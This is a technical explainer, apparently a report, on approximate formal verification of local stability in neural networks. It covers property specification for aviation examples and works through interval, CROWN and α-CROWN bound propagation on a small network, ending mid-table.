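# Approximate formal verification of local stability in neural networks, and what its unknown answers mean

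## Local stability and the three answers a verifier can give

Formal verification of neural networks is the attempt to prove mathematically that a network's output meets a requirement for every input in a given set. A common requirement is local stability, which means that the output must stay within set limits when the input changes slightly. Sensors have errors and camera images contain noise, so an engineer who wants to put a network into an aircraft has to show that disturbances of a realistic size do not push its output outside those limits.

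Exact proofs can take too long on networks of a useful size, so many evaluators use approximate verifiers, which run fast because they overestimate the range of outputs a network might produce. A correctly built approximate verifier never proves anything false, but it fairly often fails to prove something true and returns "unknown" instead. Using one well depends largely on knowing how to interpret that result.

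### Networks and neighbourhoods

A feed-forward neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, write a layer as

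x_i = σ(W_i x_{i−1} + B_i)

where x_{i−1} is the output of the layer before, W_i holds the weights, B_i holds the constants and σ is the non-linear function. A popular choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x). It leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually has only the weighted sums. The kink at zero is the source of most of the trouble in verifying these networks: without it all the layers would collapse into one big weighted sum, and finding the largest and smallest output would be easy algebra.

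Some networks are classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. The standard aviation example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* (2026) is a short exercise on it from MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB. The network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds) and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. It picks the advisory with the best score.

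Regression networks output a quantity instead of a label. The industrial case in *IPC Project ForMuLA*, by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the aircraft systems maker Collins Aerospace, is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing. With no label to keep constant, someone has to decide how far the estimate may move.

For either kind of network, local stability concerns a neighbourhood of one given input x. The usual neighbourhood contains every x′ in which no single number differs from its counterpart in x by more than a magnitude ε:

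max_i |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε

This is a square centred on x with two inputs, a cube with three, and a higher-dimensional box with more. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) also uses a restricted version, in which only some chosen inputs may change. The set of changed inputs that the property has to cover is called the perturbation set, whatever its shape. A classifier is locally robust at x if it gives every x′ in that set the same label as x. A regression network is locally stable at x if its output for every x′ in the set is within the stated limits.

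ISO/IEC 24029-2, the international standard on formal methods for neural networks, warns that a local guarantee for one test sample does not extend to the other samples in the dataset (ISO/IEC, 2023). Global properties, which cover all possible inputs, are harder to specify.

### Why sampling cannot prove stability

An evaluator can test a neighbourhood by running the network on random perturbations. If all the outputs for ten thousand samples are within limits, that is decent evidence that failures are uncommon in the neighbourhood, at least under the sampling distribution. It doesn't prove that the network stays within limits at the untested points, and there are infinitely many of those if the inputs are real numbers.

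Using a finer grid does not make this approach work. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 greyscale image, the usual format for handwritten digits, takes only its lowest or highest allowed value, there are already 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. Even checking all of them would not prove stability, because a ReLU network can have its worst output inside the box of allowed values rather than at a corner. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, a 2024 research report for EASA, note that high dimensionality immediately limits any attempt to sample exhaustively.

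A proof avoids this problem because it covers the whole set at once. For example, if x lies anywhere between −1 and 3, then ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 3. This one statement holds for infinitely many values of x. An approximate verifier combines many such statements, layer by layer, until it has bounds on the final output.

Sampling is still useful. Under the 2023 standard, statistical analysis can *demonstrate* that a system maintains its performance, but *proving* it requires formal analysis. A draft of the next part of the series, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment in December 2025, recommends statistical methods for exploring a wider range of conditions than formal methods can. Sampling can also disprove local stability by finding a single counterexample.

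### Soundness and completeness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. De Palma and her co-authors use a slightly stricter definition of completeness, in which a complete verifier always returns either a proof or a counterexample. This definition is the more practical one to keep in mind, though the verifier may need a great deal of time and memory to reach an answer.

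Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound but useless. A verifier's soundness is therefore a reason to believe its proofs, but we can't infer from it how many proofs the verifier will produce.

Approximate verifiers are sound but incomplete because they check an enclosure of the network's possible values rather than the exact set. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, explains that the computed bounds enclose every value the network can produce. If the enclosure satisfies the property, so does the network. But the enclosure also contains values the network never produces, and if some of those violate the property, the proof fails even though the property may hold.

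Software that implements this method can fall short of it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports a test of seven verifiers for ordinary program code on 912 neural-network problems with known answers. PeSCo declared 34 programs safe, but 10 of them were unsafe. None of the other six verifiers declared an unsafe program safe. Approximate verifiers for networks have a milder weakness. In rare cases, rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can push an output outside the computed bounds.

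### Proved, violated, unknown

The 2023 standard lists three possible outcomes of a formal analysis: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Comparing three ranges of outputs shows how each one arises. Suppose a network estimates a bearing's remaining life at 1,000 hours, and the requirement permits a range of 900 to 1,100 hours across the neighbourhood. The true range, which the evaluator does not know, runs from the lowest to the highest output the network gives in that neighbourhood. The range the verifier computes always contains the true range and is usually wider.

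| True range (hours) | Computed range (hours) | Is the point stable? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 to 1,040 | 920 to 1,080 | yes | proved |
| 960 to 1,040 | 870 to 1,130 | yes | unknown |
| 880 to 1,040 | 870 to 1,130 | no | unknown |

The evaluator sees only the computed range and the answer, so they cannot tell the stable network in the second row from the unstable one in the third.

For a classifier, the same reasoning applies to the margin, which is the score of the original label minus the highest score among the other labels. The permitted range is everything above zero. If the verifier's lower limit on the margin is positive, the original label scores highest everywhere in the neighbourhood, which proves local stability.

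To answer "violated", a verifier normally needs a specific input that breaks the requirement, found by a person or a search routine. The computed range of outputs is not enough, because the neighbourhood includes the original input, whose output is normally within limits. When it is, the computed range overlaps the permitted one and can't by itself establish a failure. An example in MathWorks' documentation for *verifyNetworkRobustness* runs a bound-computing method on 500 images of handwritten digits, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.1. It returned 38 proofs, no violations and 462 unknowns. These counts alone don't show how many of the 462 images are stable, which could be all or none of them.

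The ACAS Xu exercise shows both possibilities on one network. A drone is flying at 954.6 feet per second, and an intruder aircraft is 15,000 feet directly to its left, flying at 1,050 feet per second. The network advises a weak right turn. The exercise varies these two speeds and keeps the distance and angles fixed.

- At 3% uncertainty in the speeds, the verifier proves that the advice never changes.
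- At 8% it answers "unproven". It can rule out both left turns, but not clear of conflict or strong right. A tighter version of the same method then proves the property on the same 8% neighbourhood, so this unknown was hiding a stable point.
- At 25% the tighter version fails too. A search from random starting points finds a counterexample on its 50th attempt: the intruder is much slower and the network advises clear of conflict. This unknown was hiding an unstable point.

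An evaluator who stopped the search after 49 attempts would have found no violations and been left with the false impression that the property held. MathWorks does not treat the 25% result as a fault in the network. A much slower intruder may pose no threat, in which case the advice should change. "Violated" means that the property as stated is false, and sometimes the property needs correcting rather than the network.

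When a proof fails, some verifiers return a candidate counterexample taken from the enlarged set of outputs, and the evaluator runs it through the real network. If the network handles it correctly, the candidate was a false alarm, but the point is still undecided because a real counterexample may exist. Zhang and colleagues show this with a two-input network. The first candidate is a false alarm, but a real counterexample turns up after the verifier has twice split the problem into smaller cases.

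The third answer has different names in different tools and papers. MathWorks uses "unproven", De Palma and colleagues return the number 0 and call the result inconclusive, and *FAME* uses "don't know". All of these mean that the tool found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

### Unknown and timeout

In theory, a complete verifier always either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. De Palma and colleagues point out that the work can grow exponentially in the worst case, so users set time limits, and a verifier that reaches its limit without an answer is incomplete in practice. As an example, they ran a complete method on nine queries about a small breast-cancer classifier with nine inputs. It proved robustness six times, found a counterexample once and timed out twice. They say the two inputs behind the timeouts may actually be harmless.

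An evaluator learns equally little about the network from a timeout and from an approximate verifier's unknown answer, but the next steps differ. An approximate verifier that returns unknown has finished its calculation, so running it again with the same settings and a longer time limit will produce the same bounds. Only a tighter method, a smaller neighbourhood or a counterexample will change the answer. After a timeout, more time or a faster machine may be enough.

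Tools also print "unknown" for reasons unrelated to loose bounds. In the 912-problem trial, with 900 seconds allowed per problem, the verifier 2LS returned "unknown" on 894 problems and timed out on 4. Another verifier, ESBMC, never returned "unknown", but it timed out on 539 problems and ran out of memory on 211. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, many tools answer "unknown" or report an error for mathematical functions they do not support. If a results table pools these outcomes under "inconclusive", the evaluator cannot tell whether they need a better method, a bigger computer or a different tool.

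### Stability and robustness

Aviation documents and international standards use the words "stability" and "robustness" differently. In EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, stability for a trained model concerns fluctuations expected in normal operation, such as sensor noise, while robustness concerns adverse conditions, including snow or fog in front of a camera, inputs from outside the intended domain and deliberately hostile inputs. The two categories overlap somewhat, because the paper includes edge and corner cases under both.

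Belkacem and colleagues observe that ISO/IEC standards tend to put both ideas under the name of robustness, since a robust system has to keep working in any condition, regular or adverse. This is broadly right, but the 2023 standard also defines stability, as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and treats it as one robustness property among several. The December 2025 draft refers to "invariant output" under specified perturbations. Taken literally, that phrase suits a predicted label better than a prediction of a bearing's remaining life, which will shift at least slightly with almost any change in the readings.

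The verifier's calculation is the same under either vocabulary, because a box of a given size around an input gives the same mathematical problem whether the size comes from a sensor's data sheet or from a guess about an attacker. From here on, local stability means that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated neighbourhood of one given input, whatever causes the change. Local robustness is the same property for a classifier whose label must not change. The verifier's three answers are called proved, violated and unknown, even where a tool prints other words, and a timeout is called a timeout rather than unknown.

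## Stating the property to be proved

The ACAS Xu network changed its advice at 25% uncertainty in the two speeds, but the problem may have been the requirement that the advice stay the same, rather than the network. A verifier can't detect a badly chosen requirement. Before running the verifier, the evaluator has to choose the test points, how the inputs may change around each point, and how far the outputs may move in response.

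### Test points and the form of the question

A local property is centred on a particular input x. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) started from requirements that covered all inputs to a network that estimates remaining useful life. They reduced these requirements to a representative set of local properties, each centred on a point in their test dataset. They left to future work the question of how well the local properties approximate the original requirements.

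The location of the points matters as well as their number. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk on aviation practice, Cofer (2023) associates stability with small disturbances around training points and robustness with inputs near the boundary of the operating domain, the range of conditions the system is designed for. Proofs at many points in the middle of that domain are therefore weak evidence about its edges.

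Under ISO/IEC's 2023 standard, an evaluator can ask either whether the variation stays under a threshold or what the largest stable domain is. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) asked the second kind of question about fault detection on satellites, namely how far an input can move before the output becomes unstable. An evaluator can approach this by repeating the threshold question at different magnitudes of input change. With an approximate verifier, the largest magnitude that yields a proof is only a lower limit on the true answer.

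Stability is not always a sensible requirement. The 2022 draft of the ISO/IEC standard advises against using it on chaotic systems, where a tiny change in the input should sometimes produce a large change in the output. But the draft allows it for comparing networks when the regularity of the system is in doubt.

### The formulas

Let B be the perturbation set around x, and let c be the label that must not change. A classifier that picks the highest score is locally robust at x if

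f_c(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every x′ in B and every other label j

Each difference is a margin between c and one other label. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) writes the same condition as a single requirement that the smallest margin anywhere in B is positive. With five advisories there are four margins to prove, and the 8% case of ACAS Xu was unknown because the looser method proved only two.

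Deng and colleagues take c to be the label the network predicts at x. An evaluator who knows the correct label can use that instead. The two versions of the property are identical when the network classifies x correctly. When it misclassifies x, the correct-label version is already false at x itself, but the predicted-label version may still be provable, which would mean the network assigns the same wrong label throughout the neighbourhood. A proof rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which version they used.

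For a regression network, each output i needs a lower limit L_i and an upper limit U_i on its deviation:

L_i ≤ f_i(x′) − f_i(x) ≤ U_i for every x′ in B and every output i

The limits don't have to be symmetric. Overestimating a bearing's remaining life could leave a worn part in service, while underestimating it means an early replacement, so an engineer might let the prediction fall by 100 hours but rise by only 50. The formula measures change from the network's original prediction, not error relative to the true value. A network that predicts 1,000 hours for a bearing with 300 hours left can therefore pass, so accuracy needs a separate test.

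Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, a set of slides on Airbus's work, combines all the outputs and both limits into one number. If l_i and u_i are the lowest and highest permitted values of output i, then

g(x′) = max_i max( f_i(x′) − u_i , l_i − f_i(x′) )

The function g measures how far the worst output is past its limit, and it is negative if every output is strictly inside its limits. The property holds exactly when the largest value of g over B is at most 0. Suppose two outputs may range from 19 to 21 and from 38 to 42, and some perturbed input gives 20.6 and 42.3. The first output is within its range, but the second is 0.3 too high, so g is 0.3 and this input disproves the property.

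### Absolute and relative magnitudes

An absolute magnitude allows every input to change by up to the same ε, as in the MathWorks test that let every pixel of a digit change by up to 0.1. This works well when the inputs share a scale, but the raw inputs of ACAS Xu do not. A change of 0.1 feet in distance is negligible, while a change of 0.1 radians in angle is almost 6 degrees. For such inputs, the evaluator has to rescale them or give each its own ε_i.

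A relative magnitude p allows input i to change by up to p times its own size:

|x′_i − x_i| ≤ p |x_i|

A relative perturbation avoids the problem of units but fails for inputs that are zero. If x_i is 0, the permitted change is 0 whatever p is, so the verifier treats that input as exact. In an image of a white digit on a black background, where black is 0, a 5% relative perturbation would change the pen strokes but not the background. If every input were 0, B would contain only x, and a proof would be worthless as evidence of local stability.

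Normalisation can turn an ordinary input into zero. Suppose a load averages 500 units with a standard deviation of 100, and the engineers subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation before passing it to the network. A load of 500 becomes 0, so a 5% perturbation can't change it. A load of 700 becomes 2, and 5% of that is 0.1, or 10 units of the original load. Before normalisation, 5% of the same load is 35 units. An evaluator who writes "5%" should say whether it applies before or after normalisation. They can also set a minimum, so that each input may change by p |x_i| or by the sensor's basic error, whichever is larger.

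With either kind of magnitude, the perturbed inputs should stay within their valid range. For example, a pixel at 0.05 with ε = 0.1 can go up to 0.15 but not below 0. Without this limit, the verifier also covers inputs that could never occur, which loosens the bounds and may produce counterexamples that aren't valid images.

### A fixed set of inputs, or any k of them

The ACAS Xu exercise perturbed a fixed set of inputs, the two speeds, so k = 2. The perturbation set is an ordinary box with zero width in the other dimensions, and most verifiers accept it directly.

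The requirement is stronger if *any* two inputs may change, because the property must then hold for every possible pair. This suits an engineer who expects at most two faulty sensors but doesn't know which ones. Five inputs have 10 pairs, so an evaluator could check each pair as a separate box. With 216 inputs there are 23,220 pairs, and about 3.7 billion sets of five. For a 28 by 28 image, Deng and colleagues put the number of five-pixel sets at about 2.4 × 10^12. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* that there are 3.2 × 10^14 six-pixel sets.

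Replacing all these sets with one box that contains them usually fails, as Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) explain in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*. Each input can change in at least one of the sets, so the smallest box containing them all lets every input change at once. For an image whose pixels can take any value, that box is the set of all possible images, and no useful classifier gives them all the same label.

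When at most k inputs may change, a verifier can compute the exact bound for a weighted sum of the inputs, which is the form that many verifiers reduce a network to. It works out how much each input could raise the sum, then adds up the k largest amounts. If each of 784 pixels could raise the sum by 1, changing any five could raise it by 5, whereas the enclosing box would give 784 because it lets every pixel change.

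Another approach uses larger fixed sets. If a network is robust when inputs 1, 2 and 3 all change, it is also robust when only 1 and 2 change. Shapira and colleagues use this to cover many small sets with fewer large ones. With seven inputs there are 21 pairs, but seven well-chosen triples contain all of them, so seven proofs are enough. If a triple fails, the pairs inside it may still be robust, so the verifier has to split the triple.

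The share of cases that can be verified depends heavily on the method. On fully connected image classifiers where any five pixels could change, Deng and colleagues verified 87.2% of the candidate cases, against 42.5% for the strongest earlier tool. The networks and the property were the same, so the property did hold in most of the cases the earlier tool failed to verify.

Deng and colleagues use ε for the *number* of changed pixels, which this report calls k. Their pixels may take any valid value, so the perturbations are few but can be very large. An evaluator who wants to allow changes to "any k inputs, each by at most ε" can shrink each input's range to within ε of its original value, and the bound of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen still applies.

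### Airbus's stress-prediction property

In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) had to make most of these choices for an industrial network. The network takes 216 normalised loads on an aircraft and predicts 81 normalised stresses in its structure, replacing a simulation that is too slow for routine use. Its predictions could let an airline base maintenance on the stresses each aircraft has undergone rather than on worst-case assumptions about the whole fleet.

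The property lets all 216 inputs change at once, each by up to 5% of its own size. The permitted deviation of each output depends on the original prediction:

|f_i(x′) − f_i(x)| ≤ 1 if |f_i(x)| ≤ 10

|f_i(x′) − f_i(x)| ≤ 0.05 |f_i(x)| if |f_i(x)| > 10

Ducoffe and colleagues call this the "bow tie", with a "knot" for small predictions and "wings" for large ones. They chose the numbers with the help of aircraft structure experts. The rule has two cases, but both depend on the unperturbed prediction, which is known before the proof starts, so the verifier can treat the limits as constants at any given test point.

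| Original prediction | Permitted deviation | Permitted range | Deviation as a share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 to 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 1 | 9 to 11 | 10% |
| 10.1 | 0.505 | 9.595 to 10.605 | 5% |
| 20 | 1 | 19 to 21 | 5% |
| 40 | 2 | 38 to 42 | 5% |

The tolerance falls by almost half just above 10 and doesn't return to 1 until the prediction reaches 20. The paper gives no reason for this drop, which can change the result between two points even when the network behaves almost identically at both. Suppose a 5% change in the loads can move an output by up to 0.8. The output is then stable if the original prediction is 10 and unstable if it is 10.1. If the output can move by only 0.4 but the verifier's bounds allow for 0.7, the property is true at both points, but the verifier proves it at 10 and returns unknown at 10.1.

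Ducoffe and colleagues found counterexamples mostly where the original prediction was above 10, and almost none in the knot. The step in the tolerance could account for some of the counterexamples between 10 and 20, and the paper does not report how many fell in that band, so the pattern does not yet establish that the network is less stable under high stress. A simple check would be to allow a deviation of 1 or 5%, whichever is larger, which removes the step and leaves the rest of the rule unchanged. If most of the counterexamples disappeared, the tolerance would be responsible for them. Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that looser constraints need investigating.

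Using 5% for both inputs and outputs also means that a network can violate the property even if it reproduces a part's behaviour perfectly. Suppose a part's stress is the sum of the effects of two loads. If the loads contribute 15 and 5, the stress is 20, and raising both by 5% gives 21, which is just within the limit. If they contribute 30 and −10, the stress is again 20, but raising the first by 5% and weakening the second by 5% gives 31.5 − 9.5 = 22. This deviation of 2 exceeds the 1 that the property allows because the loads partly cancel but their errors add up.

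An evaluator can check a counterexample by running it through the original simulation. If the simulated stress changes as much as the predicted stress, the network is responding correctly. The 2022 ISO/IEC draft distinguishes stability, which means not responding to noise, from sensitivity, which means responding to informative changes. A 5% change in a load could be noise, if the measurement was off, or informative, if the load really changed.

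### One failure among 81 outputs

For each test point, all 81 outputs must stay within their limits throughout the neighbourhood. Each output has an upper and a lower limit, so a proof must establish 162 inequalities. One perturbed input that pushes one output past a limit is enough to make the answer "violated". If an approximate verifier proves 161 of the inequalities and can't settle the last, the answer is "unknown".

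Requiring all 81 outputs to be stable at once is much harder to satisfy than requiring any one of them to be stable. If each output were stable at 99% of test points, and the failures were independent, all 81 would be stable together at only about 44% of points. Real outputs share the same hidden layers, so their failures probably overlap and the combined figure would be higher. Ducoffe and colleagues report counterexamples at up to 45% of their test points, but this counts every point with at least one unstable output, so the share of individual predictions that are unstable may be lower. Ducoffe's slides describe most of the outputs as naturally robust and about 40% of them as problematic.

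Results for each output are therefore worth keeping alongside the combined answer. They show engineers where to strengthen the network, and they may reveal a tolerance that doesn't suit one part of the structure. Ducoffe and colleagues used the same limits for all 81 outputs, though their software allows other limits. They also suggest reconsidering whether outputs that fail systematically are relevant. That is reasonable if maintenance engineers don't need those stresses, but the decision should depend on how they use the predictions. Removing an output just because it fails would raise the proof rate without making the network more stable.

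## How an approximate verifier computes a proof

An approximate verifier computes limits on the network's output that hold for every input in the perturbation set. It does this by bound propagation, computing guaranteed lower and upper limits for each neuron, layer by layer. The simplest method keeps only these two numbers for each neuron. Tighter methods also keep a formula for how each neuron depends on the inputs, so they can prove some properties for which the simplest method returns unknown.

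### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with four inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show the difference. Let s be the sum of the inputs, and let

h₁ = ReLU(s)

h₂ = ReLU(s − 1)

f = h₁ − h₂

When s is below 0, both neurons output 0, so f is 0. When s is between 0 and 1, only h₁ is active, so f equals s. When s is above 1, both are active, so f = s − (s − 1) = 1.

Suppose each input is 0.125, so s = 0.5 and f = 0.5. Since f always lies between 0 and 1, no change to the inputs can move it by more than 0.5. If the tolerance is 0.6, the network is locally stable however much the inputs change, so any unknown answer must be due to the verifier's method rather than the network.

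Now let k of the inputs change by up to ε each. Their sum can move by up to r = kε, so s lies between 0.5 − r and 0.5 + r. It doesn't matter which k inputs change, because all inputs have the same weight. With k = 4 and ε = 0.25, r is 1 and s ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. The examples below use these values unless otherwise stated.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation gives each neuron a lower and an upper limit and nothing else. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the ranges entering a layer by their midpoints m and half-widths w. A layer of weighted sums, with weights W and constants B, turns these into

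m′ = W m + B

w′ = |W| w

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The signs don't matter for the width, because in the worst case each incoming value sits at whichever end of its range pushes the sum furthest. The new limits are m′ − w′ and m′ + w′. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so the verifier simply applies it to both limits. The same shortcut works for any increasing function, including the S-shaped functions tanh and sigmoid.

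In the example, s runs from −0.5 to 1.5 and s − 1 from −1.5 to 0.5. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies between 0 and 1.5, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. These bounds allow h₁ − h₂ to be as large as 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 and as small as 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the computed range for f is −0.5 to 1.5, twice as wide as the true range of 0 to 1.

The upper limit of 1.5 combines h₁ = 1.5 with h₂ = 0, which can't occur together. For h₁ to reach 1.5, s must be 1.5, but h₂ is 0 only when s is at most 1. The two ranges don't show that both neurons depend on the same s, so the subtraction has to allow for every combination of their values.

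For other values of r there are two cases:

- If r is at most 0.5, s stays between 0 and 1. Then h₁ = s and h₂ = 0, so f = s and the interval from 0.5 − r to 0.5 + r is exact.
- If r is above 0.5, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.5 + r, and h₂ between 0 and r − 0.5. Their difference again lies between 0.5 − r and 0.5 + r.

Intervals therefore bound the deviation by r in both cases, although the true deviation stops growing at 0.5.

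The method takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that its bounds can be quite weak on general networks, but found that suitable training could produce networks on which the bounds are tight. According to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, the best methods for training provably robust networks still rely on intervals. Such training is little help to an evaluator who has a finished network that was trained without regard to intervals.

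### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron with linear formulas that preserve its connection to the inputs. Weighted sums are already linear, so the only obstacle is the ReLU. Suppose a ReLU's incoming value z has a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU outputs z, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. Both outputs are linear, so in these cases the verifier can replace the ReLU with an exact linear formula.

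If l is below 0 and u is above 0, the neuron is undecided, or "unstable" in most papers. The verifier then needs a relaxation, a simpler region that contains the neuron's exact function. The usual one has a line above and a line below:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph is flat and then bends upward, so it never rises above this line between those points. The lower line, αz, never rises above the graph for any α from 0 to 1, because αz is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive, which are the ReLU's outputs in those two cases.

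For h₁ in the example, l is −0.5 and u is 1.5, so the upper line is 0.75(z + 0.5). At z = 0 the line is at 0.375, while the true output is 0. In general this gap is −ul/(u − l), which doubles if both limits double. Loose limits on one layer therefore produce loose relaxations, which loosen the limits on the next layer.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, a method that sets α to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise. This rule picks the slope that leaves the smaller area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is l²/2 for a slope of 1 and u²/2 for a slope of 0. DeepPoly, introduced by Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, uses the same pair of lines and the same rule, except when u equals |l|.

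Singh and colleagues keep only one lower line per neuron, either 0 or z, to stop the number of combinations from growing exponentially. Keeping both lines would fit the ReLU more closely, but with two choices per neuron, a sum of 20 undecided neurons with positive weights would have 2^20 possible lower limits, or about a million.

### Working back from the output

CROWN and DeepPoly compute bounds in the following steps.

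1. Compute l and u for each neuron in the first hidden layer directly from the perturbation set.
2. Replace each ReLU in that layer with its exact formula or, if it is undecided, with its two lines.
3. Write the incoming value of a neuron in the next layer as a weighted sum of the outputs before it, and substitute the lines. For an upper limit, use the upper line where the coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. For a lower limit, do the reverse.
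4. Continue substituting backwards until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Find the largest or smallest value of the resulting formula over the perturbation set, which gives u or l for that neuron.
6. Repeat for every neuron in the layer, then for each later layer, and finally for the output.

Step 5 needs no search. If the formula has coefficient a_i on input i, and that input may change by up to ε_i, the formula's largest value is its value at the original input plus the sum of |a_i| ε_i. Each perturbed input i therefore adds |a_i| ε_i to the bound. *FAME* uses these contributions, computed with CROWN, to find groups of inputs that can vary together without invalidating a proof.

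Singh and colleagues work through a network that shows why substituting all the way back to the inputs gives tighter bounds. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The next layer adds the neurons' outputs. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron's output is at most 2, and intervals give an upper limit of 4 on the sum. The neurons' linear upper bounds are 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. When the verifier adds them, x₂ cancels and leaves x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2, so the linear bounds remove half of the excess, because they keep track of how each neuron depends on x₂.

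The same cancellation matters at the output of a classifier. Later in that example, one label's score lies between 1 and 5.5 and the other's between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't establish which score is higher. But the two scores share a term, which cancels when the verifier substitutes back from their difference, called the margin. The margin then lies between 1 and 4, which proves that the label never changes. A verifier should therefore bound each margin directly instead of comparing separate ranges for the scores. Gowal and colleagues similarly tighten interval bounds by merging the margin with the network's last layer.

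### Plain CROWN on the four-input network

With CROWN's slope rule, linear bounds turn out to be no better than intervals on the four-input network. Take r = 1 again. For h₁, u = 1.5 is larger than |l| = 0.5, so its lower line has slope 1. For h₂, u = 0.5 is smaller than |l| = 1.5, so its lower line is 0. The lines, written in terms of s, are

s ≤ h₁ ≤ 0.75(s + 0.5)

0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.25(s + 0.5)

The upper limit on f = h₁ − h₂ uses the upper line for h₁ and the lower line for h₂, which gives 0.75(s + 0.5). This is largest at s = 1.5, where it equals 1.5. The lower limit uses the lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂, which gives s − 0.25(s + 0.5) = 0.75s − 0.125. This is smallest at s = −0.5, where it equals −0.5. The range is again −0.5 to 1.5.

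This happens for every r above 0.5. The upper formula is (0.5 + r)(s − 0.5 + r)/(2r), which reaches 0.5 + r at the largest s. The lower formula is s − (r − 0.5)(s − 0.5 + r)/(2r), which falls to 0.5 − r at the smallest s. When r is at most 0.5, neither neuron is undecided and the answer is exact. So plain CROWN bounds the deviation by r, just as intervals do.

The rule picks each slope based on only one neuron. A lower line of 0 is the closest fit to h₂ by area, but it doesn't capture the rise in h₂ when s is large, which keeps f low.

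Plain CROWN can be looser than intervals. If the output were just h₁, the rule would still choose slope 1 and give a lower limit of −0.5, while intervals would give 0 because a ReLU is never negative. Both limits are sound, so a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one.

### Optimising the slopes

Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound lower line, so a verifier can search for slopes that tighten the final bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method that later papers call α-CROWN. The method starts with slopes from a quick rule, then computes the bound and how a small change in each slope would affect it. It adjusts the slopes accordingly, moves any that fall outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end, and repeats the process from the new slopes. The bound is sound after every round, so the search can stop at any point.

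In the four-input network, the best slopes can be found by hand. For the upper limit, let the lower line of h₂ be α(s − 1). Then, for r of at least 0.5,

f ≤ (0.5 + r)(s − 0.5 + r)/(2r) − α(s − 1)

The right-hand side is a straight line in s, so its largest value is at one end of the range:

- At s = 0.5 + r it equals 0.5 + r − α(r − 0.5), which falls as α rises.
- At s = 0.5 − r it equals α(r + 0.5), which rises with α.

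The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal. This happens at α = (r + 0.5)/(2r), which is never above 1 when r is at least 0.5. The upper limit is then (r + 0.5)²/(2r). Subtracting the original output of 0.5 gives the bound on the upward deviation:

(r + 0.5)²/(2r) − 0.5 = (r² + 0.25)/(2r)

The lower limit is found the same way, with αs as the lower line of h₁. The expression to minimise over s is αs − (r − 0.5)(s − 0.5 + r)/(2r), which equals −α(r − 0.5) at the bottom of the range and α(r + 0.5) − (r − 0.5) at the top. The two values are equal when α = (r − 0.5)/(2r), which gives a lower limit on f of −(r − 0.5)²/(2r). This limit is again (r² + 0.25)/(2r) away from 0.5, so the same bound holds in both directions.

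At r = 1, the best slope is 0.75 for h₂ in the upper limit and 0.25 for h₁ in the lower limit. The computed range shrinks from −0.5 to 1.5 down to −0.125 to 1.125. This table gives the deviation bounds for ε = 0.25 and a tolerance of 0.6:

| Perturbed inputs k | r = kε | True largest deviation | Intervals | Plain CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25, proved | 0.25, proved | 0.25, proved |
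| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50, proved | 0.50, proved | 0.50, proved |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75, unknown | 0.75, unknown | 0.542, proved |
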